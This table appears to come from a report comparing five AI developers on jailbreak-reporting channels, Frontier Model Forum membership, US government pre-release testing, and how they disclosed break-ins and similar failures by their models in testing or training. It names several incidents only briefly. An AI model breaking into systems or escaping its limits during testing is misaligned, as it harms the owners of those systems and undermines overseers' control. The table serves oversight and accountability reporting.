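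| Developer | Jailbreaks that outsiders find | Sharing with rivals | US government testing before release | Break-ins and similar failures in testing or training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Open channel for hacking; by application for weapons | Member of the Frontier Model Forum | Agreement predates 2025 | Published in detail after its own searches; broad outside review agreed |
| OpenAI | By application, for biology | Member | Agreement predates 2025 | Published the Hugging Face and Irregular cases within days; outsiders revealed the wiki and RubyGems cases |
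| Google | No dedicated channel | Member | Agreement announced in May 2026 | Confirmed briefly after a newspaper's inquiry |
| Meta | Excluded from its vulnerability programme | Member | Not among the companies named in May 2026 | Confirmed briefly as the press reported it; fuller account promised |
| SpaceXAI | Email address, where one serious report got no substantive reply | Not a member | Agreement announced in May 2026 | Not publicly linked to Irregular's tests |
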